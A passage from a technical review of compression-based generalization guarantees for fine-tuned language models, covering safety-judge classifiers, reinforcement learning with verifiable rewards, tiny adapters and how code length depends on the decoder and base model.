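The confidence level uses about 3 of these nats and the end marker about 16, which leaves 2,567 nats, or roughly 3,700 bits, for the code. This is the limit for a model with no training errors. If the model mislabeled a fifth of the training sentences, the limit would be about 860 bits.

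Even the higher figure allows only an eighth of a bit for each of the 30,000 coordinates. An arithmetic code can be this short only if more than 98 percent of the coordinates round to the same value. If each coordinate had taken one bit, the penalty alone would have exceeded 100 percent.

Subspace dimension and code length can rank adapters in opposite orders, which is a problem for treating dimension as a description length, as Aghajanyan and colleagues did. Their 207 coordinates for RoBERTa-large take 6,624 bits at 32 bits each. The CoLA adapter has 145 times as many coordinates but a shorter description. The models and tasks differ, so these figures don't show which task is harder. The code length depends on how many of the available directions training used, and how precisely.

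For QQP, the same calculation gives a limit of about 130,000 bits, or more than 4 per coordinate, which rules out very little.

### Certifying safety judges

The GLUE experiment was a short appendix, but Lamb and colleagues made fine-tuned classifiers their main subject and studied safety judges. A safety judge, or guardrail model, is a language model that classifies a user's message to another model, that model's reply, or both as safe or unsafe. Companies use them to decide whether to block an output or pass it on to a person. Lamb and colleagues started from five published judges: Llama Guard 3 with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each one on four datasets that define "unsafe" differently.

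The smallest dataset, Egida, contains replies from ten open models to attempts to get harmful answers from them. OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts. In Aegis 2.0, an exchange counts as unsafe if either the prompt or the reply is unsafe, while in BeaverTails the label depends only on the reply.

For each judge and dataset, Lamb and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA, LoRA-XS and several versions of TinyLoRA, including LoRA-GT, the version with a single scale for all layers. They rounded the trained numbers to 2 or 4 bits, computed the Catoni-style bound at 95 percent confidence, and measured the error on separate test examples. The ranges below cover the five judges, after rounding:

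| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Guarantee, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The upper bound on error for ordinary LoRA is 100 percent in every case. On BeaverTails, its files range from 0.8 million to 28 million bits. A list of all the training labels would need only about 300,000 bits, so even the shortest file could hold the list more than twice over, and no bound based on length can rule out that the file simply stores the labels. The test errors show that LoRA still generalizes well.

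Lamb and colleagues also computed guarantees for the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability that an example is unsafe and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). This loss penalizes misplaced confidence, which matters if a company blocks an output only when that probability exceeds a threshold. LoRA-GT had the tightest guarantee in all 40 combinations of five judges, four datasets and two losses.

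Its actual error was higher than LoRA's, though. On BeaverTails the difference was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the judge. Lamb and colleagues call the cost generally slight, but on Egida it reached 9.2 points, and for the smaller Llama Guard on Aegis it was 16.4 points, with the error rising from 11.8 to 28.2 percent. Rounding explains little of this last gap, since the same adapter already had an error of 26.8 percent before rounding. A handful of trained numbers was apparently too few to teach that judge the Aegis rules. (The Egida figures are rough, because that test set has only 196 examples.)

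### Stricter baselines and repeated examples

The BeaverTails guarantees remain strong against the stricter baseline, a judge that always gives the more common answer. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that 55.36 percent of the full dataset is unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would be wrong 44.6 percent of the time, about twice the error rate allowed by the weakest guarantee. For OpenAI Moderation, *Granite Guardian* (2024) counts 1,158 harmless prompts and 522 harmful ones, so always answering "safe" would be wrong 31.1 percent of the time. All five guarantees are lower than this, but the weakest is lower by only 0.6 percentage points.

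Some of the Brier guarantees are worse than the loss a judge would get by giving every example the same probability of being unsafe. A constant answer of 50 percent has a Brier loss of 0.25, but the five guarantees on Egida, which Lamb and colleagues describe as non-vacuous, lie between 0.307 and 0.337. On OpenAI Moderation, a constant answer of 31 percent would score 0.214, and the guarantees start at 0.217. On BeaverTails, the guarantees are between 0.129 and 0.160, well below the 0.247 that the best constant answer would score.

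The BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 rows but only 99,734 different pairs of prompt and reply, because on average more than three people labeled each pair. It has only 16,851 different prompts. Rows that repeat a pair aren't independent draws, so the problem described for the email threads occurs here. Counting each prompt as one example gives a rough estimate of the effect, and leaves about 15,000 examples for training. The adapter for the larger Llama Guard stores 128 numbers at 4 bits each and a 16-bit scale. With 15,000 examples, the guaranteed limit on its error rate would rise from 20 percent to roughly 28 percent. This is still far better than always answering "unsafe", so a weaker form of the result holds.

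### Adapter length and base-model size

The largest judge has 13 times as many weights as the smallest, yet their guarantees on BeaverTails are close, at 16.9 and 17.4 percent. The base model's weights add nothing to the message length, and the amount LoRA-GT adds depends on the number of layers. With one 2-bit number per layer, the numbers and the shared scale take at most 88 bits for any of the five judges, since none has more than 36 layers. LoRA's matrices also grow with the width of the model.

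Lamb and colleagues found that shorter adapter types had tighter guarantees across the 40 cases, with one exception. They conclude that the complexity of the adaptation affects tightness more than the size of the base model does. This is correct, but much of it follows directly from the formula for the guarantee, which includes the adapter's length, and LoRA's files are more than a thousand times as long as LoRA-GT's. In all 20 classification cases, LoRA had the worst guarantee but a lower test error than LoRA-XS or LoRA-GT. The results therefore show that tighter guarantees can be proved for shorter adapters, but not that shorter adapters generalize better.

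The base model still affects the bound through the training error, and this effect is clearest when there is enough data to make the penalty small. On Aegis, LoRA-GT gave an error bound of 17.8 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard and 32.2 percent for the smaller Llama Guard. Most of the gap comes from how often each adapted judge is wrong.

Such short adapters can work because the judges already classify most replies correctly without them. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, introduced the Egida dataset and had five people label 1,000 replies as a check on the larger Llama Guard. Without an adapter, Llama Guard agreed with the human raters 77.67 percent of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another (75.48 percent). They collected these labels to test an existing model, so that model can't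 have trained on them, and contamination is not a concern for this combination of judge and dataset.

The judge can also be bounded without fine-tuning, and because no fine-tuned weights have to be encoded, its bound has no compression term. If it also disagreed with the majority label on about 22 percent of the 792 training examples, the ordinary bound for a model fixed in advance would guarantee an error below 27 percent. The 22 percent is only an approximation, because agreement with a majority label can differ from agreement with individual raters. The fine-tuned judge has a weaker guarantee of 38.2 percent, although its test error is only 14.3 percent. On a dataset this small, fine-tuning probably made the judge more accurate but weakened the guarantee.

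### Why not use a test set?

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to keep some labeled examples out of training and count the errors on them. The bound then needs no complexity penalty, so it works for any adapter, but the developer has fewer examples to train on.

Lamb and colleagues compared the compression bound with the held-out bound, holding out between 0.1 and 50 percent of the training data. At the smallest fractions, the compression bound was tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. This advantage means little, because 0.1 percent of Egida is a single example. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10 percent of the data on Egida (roughly 80 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (roughly 130), and at around 1 percent on Aegis (roughly 290). On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

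The test sets that Lamb and colleagues had already set aside also give tighter bounds than compression does. On Egida, the compression bound for the largest Qwen3Guard with LoRA-GT guarantees an error rate of at most 36.0 percent. The judge made 31 mistakes on the 196 test examples, which gives a standard test-set bound of 23 percent. With ordinary LoRA, the same judge has no useful compression guarantee, but it made only 19 test mistakes, which gives a bound of about 17.5 percent after correcting for choosing the best of six LoRA settings. A company that wants the strongest guarantee for its judge should therefore use ordinary LoRA and hold out a few dozen to a few hundred examples for testing.

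*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) compared PAC-Bayes bounds with test-set bounds on simple artificial classification problems with as few as 30 examples. Setting data aside for testing should hurt most when there is so little of it. The sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees, even when both the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound were optimized by computer.

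Lamb and colleagues reply that the two methods serve different purposes. A held-out bound gives a thousand-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter the same guarantee if they make the same number of mistakes, so it can't show how generalization depends on complexity. This doesn't matter when deciding whether to deploy a judge, since two judges that are wrong equally often should get the same guarantee, but it matters for measuring how much fine-tuning taught a model. The BeaverTails result for the largest Qwen3Guard shows that a correction of around 100 bits is enough to bring its error below 17 percent, which an error count alone can't show. Listing the correction's length next to the test error would also show this, but the theorem makes it possible to bound the error on new examples using only the length and the training error.

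Choosing an adapter by its compression bound can also mean choosing a less accurate one. For the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues compared the LoRA-GT setting with the tightest guarantee to the one with the fewest errors on a held-out tenth of the data. Averaged over the four datasets, the test errors were close, at 21.7 and 20.9 percent respectively. On Egida, however, a 2-bit adapter with one number per layer had the tightest guarantee and a test error of 20.4 percent, while a 4-bit adapter with four numbers per layer had the fewest held-out errors and a test error of 16.8 percent. The 4-bit adapter's guarantee was looser because the penalty for its longer file outweighed its improvement in accuracy.

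### Guarantees for models that don't compress

A developer can also deploy an ordinary fine-tuned model and use a compressed one only to prove a bound. The deployed model's bound is the compressed model's bound plus the rate at which the two models disagree. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) developed this idea for several losses and applied it to GPT-2 and to DistilBERT, a smaller language model, both fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For each, they used SubLoRA to train a compressed model of about 2 kilobytes to imitate the fine-tuned model's answers on unlabeled reviews.

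The Huber loss used to measure performance grows with the probability a model assigns to the wrong answer, up to a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a guarantee of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a guarantee of 0.152. Assigning a 50 percent probability to each answer for every review would give a loss of 0.08, so only DistilBERT's guarantee is better than that baseline.

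GPT-2's stand-in imitated the original model less closely than DistilBERT's did, with a test loss of 0.035 compared with 0.015. A longer file might have allowed a closer imitation, but it would also have increased the complexity penalty in both the bound on the stand-in's own error and the bound on its disagreement with the original. Both bounds need the penalty because the stand-in trained on the unlabeled reviews as well as the labeled ones.

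## Bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning

A safety judge gives each input one label, so its weights determine exactly which inputs it gets wrong. A model that solves math problems picks each token of its answer at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples several answers to a prompt, and a program scores each one, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running tests on the code. Training then makes answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm of this kind.

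The bound applies to the expected reward R(h), averaged over new prompts and the answers the model might give. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, R(h) is the model's accuracy, and the guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy rather than an upper bound on error. A developer estimates R(h) from m training prompts with n sampled answers each. The estimate can be too high because the prompts happened to suit the model, or because the sampled answers happened to be better than the model's average.

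The finite-hypothesis bound accounts for chance in which prompts are sampled, but not in which answers are sampled. Its proof requires data that exist before the hypothesis is chosen, and in reinforcement learning each hypothesis generates its own answers.

### Moving the randomness out of the model

Zhu and colleagues solve this problem with the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token v, a language model computes a score ℓ_v. At temperature τ, it picks v with probability proportional to exp(ℓ_v/τ). There is another way to make the same choice: draw a random number ξ_v for every token from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and take the token with the largest value of

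ℓ_v/τ + ξ_v

To see why this gives the right probabilities, suppose each token v has an alarm clock that rings after a time E_v/λ_v, where λ_v is the clock's rate and E_v is a random number drawn separately for each token from the standard exponential distribution. Token v's clock rings first with probability λ_v divided by the sum of all the rates. If we set λ_v = exp(ℓ_v/τ), this is the model's probability for v. The clock that rings first has the smallest E_v/λ_v, and therefore the largest ℓ_v/τ − log E_v. The Gumbel distribution is the distribution of −log E_v.

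The distribution of the noise does not depend on the model, so one can draw the noise for every position in an answer in advance and use the same draws with any adapter. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to a model that queries a database over several turns, provided the database always gives the same reply to the same exchange. The theorem does not cover a live service whose replies change between training and deployment.

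### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ(1 + 1/√n) √( (C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h) + log(2/δ)) / 2m )

R̂(h) is the average reward over the mn sampled answers, Δ is the width of the reward's range, and C(h) is again the file length in bits.

The proof splits the possible overestimate into two parts, using the average reward the model would get on the m training prompts with unlimited attempts at each. The difference between R(h) and this average depends only on the choice of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality over m prompts bounds this difference, giving the 1 in the bracket. The difference between the average and R̂(h) depends only on the noise. It involves mn independent draws, so its bound is smaller by a factor of √n. Each part gets half the failure probability, which gives the 2 in log(2/δ).

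The two parts are equally large with one answer per prompt, but with 64 answers per prompt the second part is an eighth of the first. Reducing the first part requires more prompts or a shorter file, not more answers per prompt.

Generating 64 answers for each of the 456,285 prompts would require 29 million answers, so Zhu and colleagues estimate R̂(h) from 4,096 prompts drawn at random, much as Lotfi and colleagues did with documents. This adds a third penalty, which is 2.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The failure probability must now cover three events, so log(2/δ) becomes log(3/δ).

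A simpler proof would suffice for this evaluation because the answers come from a model that has finished training. The average rewards on the 4,096 prompts are therefore independent draws whose mean equals the model's long-run average on the training prompts. The 2.2 points already account for random variation in the answers, so dropping the separate term for it would improve the weakest of the four guarantees by about one point. The Gumbel-max version is needed when the same noise must be used to compare many candidate adapters.

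### Training a large adapter and sending a small one

Reinforcement learning works poorly with few trainable numbers because one score per answer gives little guidance. Zhu and colleagues get around this in three steps, all starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights.

They first train a teacher, an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64, by RLVR. They then train a student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training pulls its probability for each token toward the teacher's. The student's adapter is a TinyLoRA with 16 trained numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They round each number to one of five values and compress the result, as described in the section on coding.

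The teacher's adapter is far too large to give a useful bound, but it is not part of the message. The bound counts only the size of the file that the receiver decodes, so a developer can search with as many trainable parameters as the hardware allows, as long as the final model has a short description.

The four training sets cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL, which means turning a question into a database query. The code lengths in the table are from the paper's appendix, and the penalties follow from them by the theorem:

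| Domain | Prompts | Code length, bits | Penalty for prompts | Penalty for sampled answers | Total with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

All four files are smaller than a kilobyte. The totals agree with the reported gap of 6 to 11 points between the students' accuracy and the guarantees. The paper puts the penalty for prompts at 7 to 8 points in the first three domains, but its code lengths support this only for mathematics. The guarantees are 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B. The students keep 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy and are on average 14,796 times more compressible.

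Removing distillation and training the small adapter directly by RLVR lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with a rank-1 LoRA made the guarantee vacuous at every rounding precision. Even with a base model that had half as many weights, rank-1 LoRA's guarantee was barely better than random guessing and lower than that model's accuracy before training. Rounding to five values is a compromise. The researchers' blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, reports that rounding to 1 bit ruined every variant, while finer rounding lengthened the file faster than it improved accuracy.

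### How much the guarantees add

The size of the gain depends partly on how the checker scores the untrained model. On text-to-SQL, Qwen3.5-4B is right about 5 percent of the time before training, and the bound guarantees at least about 56 percent accuracy after it. But the checker accepts a query only if the model puts it between particular tags, so some of the improvement may come from learning to use the tags.

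The text-to-SQL questions also share 16,583 databases, with about 150 questions per database, so the guarantee covers new questions about these databases. For a guarantee about databases the model has never seen, each database would have to count as one example, and the penalty would exceed 40 points.

Each stage of training used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), so the two final runs together left at least 94 percent of every dataset unused. The "training" accuracy in the bound is therefore almost entirely accuracy on prompts those runs never used. If the developers had set aside 4,096 prompts from the start, an ordinary test-set bound would have had a penalty of 1.9 points instead of 6 to 11. As with the safety judges, a test set would certify the model better, and the compression bound is useful mainly for showing how short the correction is. On text-to-SQL, a correction of less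 than a kilobyte accounts for most of what the teacher gained over the untrained model.

The four guarantees also hold only if the base model has not seen the training sample. The datasets come from public collections that predate Qwen3.5's release in February 2026, so the base model may have seen some of the sample.

### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company, offers a reason to expect short files from reinforcement learning. In the simplest algorithms of this type, called policy gradient methods, the update after one answer is a product:

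G = S × A

S is the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely. A, the advantage, is a single number that records how far the reward was above or below average. S depends on the model and the answer it sampled, but not on which answers the checker accepts. Everything the update reveals about the checker has to pass through A. In information-theoretic terms, if F is the unknown reward function,

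I(G; F | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information that the update carries about F, given everything earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, the entropy is at most about 1 bit per answer, and it is lower when the outcome is predictable. A problem the model solves one time in a hundred gives 0.08 bits per answer on average, and one it never solves gives none.

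In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given solution, and each token can carry about a bit, so a thousand-token solution may convey a thousand times as much as one reward. In one of Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, a model trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each. At no more than one bit per reward, that is at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for that model has 3 million trainable numbers, which is ample room for this much information, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, or at most 5.3 million bits.

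These bits measure how much training could learn from the checker, not the length of the resulting file. Given the base model, the prompts and the random seeds, anyone could rerun training exactly from the list of rewards, without the answer key. With these inputs, the list fully describes the adapter, whatever its rank. But it can't serve as a code for the compression bound, because the decoder would need the prompts, which are part of the sample.

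In Zhu and colleagues' work, each teacher sampled 102,400 answers, so it received at most 102,400 bits in the three domains with right-or-wrong rewards. Each student learned only from its teacher, without direct access to the checker. The student's file is 3 to 8 percent of 102,400 bits, so the argument allows for much longer files than the students needed. The argument also applies only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that learned to predict its environment could extract more information from each attempt.

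### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues produced much smaller adapters. They used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school math problems. With a TinyLoRA adapter of 13 parameters, which takes up 26 bytes at 16 bits per parameter, the model reached 91 percent accuracy. With 120 parameters, it reached 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent with adapters of the same sizes, and it needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

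The paper's text gives the model's accuracy before training as 76 percent, but one of its tables gives 88.2 percent, so the 13 numbers improved the model by either 15 points or 3. By a rough calculation with the finite-hypothesis bound, the penalty for 208 bits and 7,500 problems is about 10 points. If the model did as well on its training problems as on the test, the bound would guarantee an accuracy of around 81 percent, which is higher than the starting accuracy only if the 76 percent figure is correct.

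According to the same table, training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the average score on six math tests from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. The table's scores for the untrained model come from an earlier study that applied GRPO to models without instruction tuning, so they may not be the right comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models and scored each one the same way before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning gained 6.9 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 4 trained parameters, and 16.9 points with 256. Ordinary LoRA, with 81 million parameters, gained 28.5 points, so training 4 parameters gave about a quarter of its gain. The instruction-tuned version gained only 2.9 points even with ordinary LoRA. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek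 models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points with up to 4 parameters.

Morris and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to the information each method supplies. A written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the adapter has to learn the wording and layout along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward vary from sample to sample and cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment also changed who wrote the solutions. The supervised model imitated text from another source, while the other model learned from its own answers. In the distillation experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the student got dense feedback on its own answers, and its small adapter did better than with rewards alone. A small adapter can therefore learn without sparse feedback, and it may matter more that the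 model practices on its own answers.

### Selecting an ability or teaching a new one

A few hundred bits can't encode much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example toward longer answers. If so, reinforcement learning selects an ability the model learned in pretraining. It might instead teach something new that has a short description, such as a reusable method or the objective of finding answers the checker will accept.

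There is strong evidence for selection on standard math problems. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a model's answers and left its weights unchanged. When the answers began with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay", the accuracy of the open model Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. They chose this opening from 20 that the model was already likely to produce on 30 sample problems. If sender and receiver agree on those problems beforehand, both can rebuild the list of 20, and a 5-bit message is enough to identify the opening.

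The cue works because of the model's earlier training. "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last part of Olmo's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues repeated a portion of that training with "okay" replaced by "chicken". When they made the model open with "Chicken", it solved 37.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited text. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65.

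Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with a search over the values of up to 4 numbers, scoring each setting by how many problems the model solved with it. The search did at least as well as GRPO on most models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that for large models, making many random changes to the weights, keeping the best few changed versions and combining their answers by vote is competitive with GRPO. In small models, helpful changes are too rare to find this way. If the sender and receiver share the random seed, identifying the best of a thousand changes takes only 10 bits.

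Solving a problem after training doesn't by itself show a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

On harder problems, choosing the opening recovers only part of the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Making the untrained model start with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of this gain. Letting the untrained model write the answer, but substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, recovered 90.5 percent. They differed at about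 4 percent of positions, or about 250 tokens per answer. The substituted tokens depend on the problem and on what the model has written so far, so no single fixed phrase can replace them.

The argument about bits per answer also predicts that selection stops working when every attempt at a problem fails, because all the advantages are then zero and the model learns nothing from it. Consistent with this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary RLVR barely changed the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, lowering it by 0.5 points on average. When they added a few worked solutions from a teacher before each round of reinforcement learning, the share rose 9.8 points above that of the untrained models. The worked solutions gave the models information that the rewards could not. *Demystifying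 Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the starting point. With sparse rewards, a model that already showed a target behavior 26.6 percent of the time learned to produce it reliably, while one that showed it 3.9 percent of the time did not. With denser rewards, both succeeded.

The best evidence that rewards alone can teach something new comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network to replace short strings of letters by fixed rules, one replacement at a time. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. Some of the problems had step-by-step solutions too long for the output limit. The network learned to combine several replacements into one valid step, a kind of step absent from its pretraining data. On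 the two hardest levels, the network solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem before the reward training, but afterwards it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The researchers found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. The new steps were still built from rules the network had already learned, and they became the most common kind only after about 12,500 training iterations.

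For adapters of a few hundred bits, selection among methods the model already has is the better explanation. It accounts for why the same tiny adapter helps Qwen but hardly helps Llama, and why an opening word, which describes no objective, can match the gain from training. Longer training can add new methods, and a file of several thousand bits, like the students' files, has room for some. The file's length doesn't show whether it contains a new method, a better choice among old ones, or both.

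## Why the same training data can cost different numbers of bits

An 80-bit file describes a safety judge only to a receiver who has the right decoder. A receiver with another decoder would need another file, perhaps a much longer one. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem: for any two universal programming languages, there is a constant α such that the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ in length by at most α. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove the same for the shortest program that reaches performance δ on a task T:

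−α ≤ C₁(T, δ) − C₂(T, δ) ≤ α

Here C₁ and C₂ are the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages. The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in the second language gives an equivalent program in the first. The interpreter has the same length whatever the task, so it adds a constant number of bits. The same argument works in the other direction, and α is the larger of the two constants.

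### When the constant is larger than the code

The theorem is useful for very long descriptions. A million-bit interpreter changes the length of a trillion-bit description by one part in a million. For an 80-bit adapter, though, the constant can be much larger than the description itself. Any decoder can also be modified to give any chosen adapter a one-bit code. The new decoder outputs that adapter if the file begins with 0. If the file begins with 1, it drops the 1 and passes the rest to the old decoder, so every other adapter's code is one bit longer. Both decoders give valid bounds as long as someone fixed them before seeing the data, so the code length in a valid bound depends on the decoder as well as the task.

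In fine-tuning, the decoder contains an entire base model. To read files written for a different base model, it would also need that model or instructions for building it. The weights of Qwen3.5-4B take about 64 billion bits at 16 bits each, which is 8 million times the length of the longest adapter file that Zhu and colleagues made for it. The theorem therefore allows the file lengths for the same task on two base models to differ by almost any amount.

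The number of bits also depends on how much of the rest of the decoder is counted. Zhu and colleagues count none of it, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the Python script that runs the adapted model, but not the libraries it calls. These scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, about as much as Zhu and colleagues' complete adapter files. With one of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs, which was 4,358 bits long, the open model Olmo3-32B solved 72.2 percent of the GSM8K math problems. If this program used a prompt, as most of their shortest programs did, the script took 3,704 bits and the prompt about 650.

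The number of bits also depends on how the change to the model is encoded. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, prompts gave the shortest programs, compressed training examples (which the receiver uses to retrain its own copy of the model) did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best at the longest. But the only adapters they tested were LoRA and a variant that learns its own precision. An adapter like TinyLoRA might have been competitive at short lengths too.

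Changing the base model had a larger effect. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. For the version its developers had trained further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. That further training had included the GSM8K training data, so the decoder already contained some of the information that the message would otherwise have included.

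Even with the same base model and the same trained numbers, the choice of code can determine whether tasks seem to differ in encoded length. Zhu and colleagues' four adapters all have the same encoded length when each coordinate gets a fixed number of bits, and their lengths differ only under the paper's adaptive code.

### Measuring what the behavior needs

David and colleagues separate compression from training. They train a LoRA adapter once, compress it to a range of file sizes, reload each file into the frozen base model, and measure the loss on held-out examples. Let L₀ be the loss of the base model alone, L_raw the loss with the uncompressed adapter, and L_r the loss with the adapter compressed to rate r. The share of the gain that survives is

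Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw)

The behavioral rate R*(0.90) is the smallest measured rate r at which the compressed adapter keeps at least 90% of the original adapter's loss reduction. For example, if the adapter lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.50, its compressed version has to lower it to 0.53 or less. The rate is the size of the whole file in bits, including everything needed to decode it, divided by the number of values in the uncompressed adapter. For rates below one bit per value, the code drops some of the adapter's 16 rank directions and rounds the rest.

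The base models come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and have between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The datasets include math solutions, computer code, news summaries, dialogue, general instructions and XBRL tagging (labeling items in financial reports).

These rates correspond to large files. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million values, so at the math rate of 0.41 bits per value it takes up about 2 megabytes. This is compatible with the 26-byte adapter that Morris and colleagues trained for the instruction-tuned version of the model, because the two studies measure different things. David and colleagues measure how far a particular large adapter can be compressed while still predicting the text of written solutions. Morris and colleagues trained a tiny adapter from the start and required only correct final answers.

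### A smaller weight error can do more damage

A compressed adapter can match the original weights more closely yet perform worse, so weight error is an unreliable way to judge it. David and colleagues found an example on Mistral-7B, where an uncompressed adapter raised accuracy on GSM8K by 61.5 percentage points. They compressed it to about one bit per value in two ways. Uniform rounding gave a relative weight error of 0.56 and kept 86 percent of the gain. A code designed to minimize weight error reduced the error to 0.54 but kept only 3 percent of the gain.

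The second code saved bits by deleting whole rows of the adapter's matrices. This barely affected the total weight error, but the model's performance depended on those rows. When David and colleagues prevented the code from deleting rows, it also kept 86 percent of the gain at almost the same file size. Another code, with a much larger weight error of 0.88, still kept 61 percent of the gain at only 0.63 bits per value.

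The reason is that the loss is more sensitive to some changes than to others. Near a minimum of the loss, an error e in the weights raises it by about

½ eᵀHe

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose an adapter has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1. An error of 0.1 in the first raises the loss by 0.5, while an error of 0.5 in the second raises it by only 0.125, although its squared size is 25 times as large. The formula works only for small errors, and David and colleagues found that it fails below one bit per value. The same effect probably explains why Lamb and colleagues' search for the scale with the lowest weight error worsened the guarantees of 19 of their 60 safety-judge adapters.

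### The same datasets in a different order

For a fixed base model and type of data, the behavioral rate depends on the amount of training content. David and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on between 2,000 and 32,000 different math examples while keeping the number of training steps constant, so the model saw each example less often in the larger sets. The rate rose with the number of different examples. It also tended to rise when they held the number of examples at 8,000 but drew them from a wider range of original problems. But across different types of data, the number of examples did not predict the rate.

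The dataset with the lowest rate can differ between base models. David and colleagues measured the rates of three datasets on seven base models. XBRL tagging had the lowest rate on six of them, but math had a lower rate on Qwen2.5-7B. A property of the datasets alone could not produce this reversal, because it would rank them the same way for every base model.

Related base models can also need very different numbers of bits for the same data. The math data needed 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version already specialized for mathematics. The higher rate doesn't mean that the specialized model had more to learn, because R*(0.90) is the rate needed to keep 90 percent of each model's own gain, and those gains may differ in size and kind.

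### Predicting the rate

David and colleagues tried to predict the rate before training. For each training example, they computed a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the loss on that example. They combined the gradients into a statistic that is large when the gradients are large and point in many different directions. Across 24 training sets, its rank correlation with the behavioral rate was 0.92 on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

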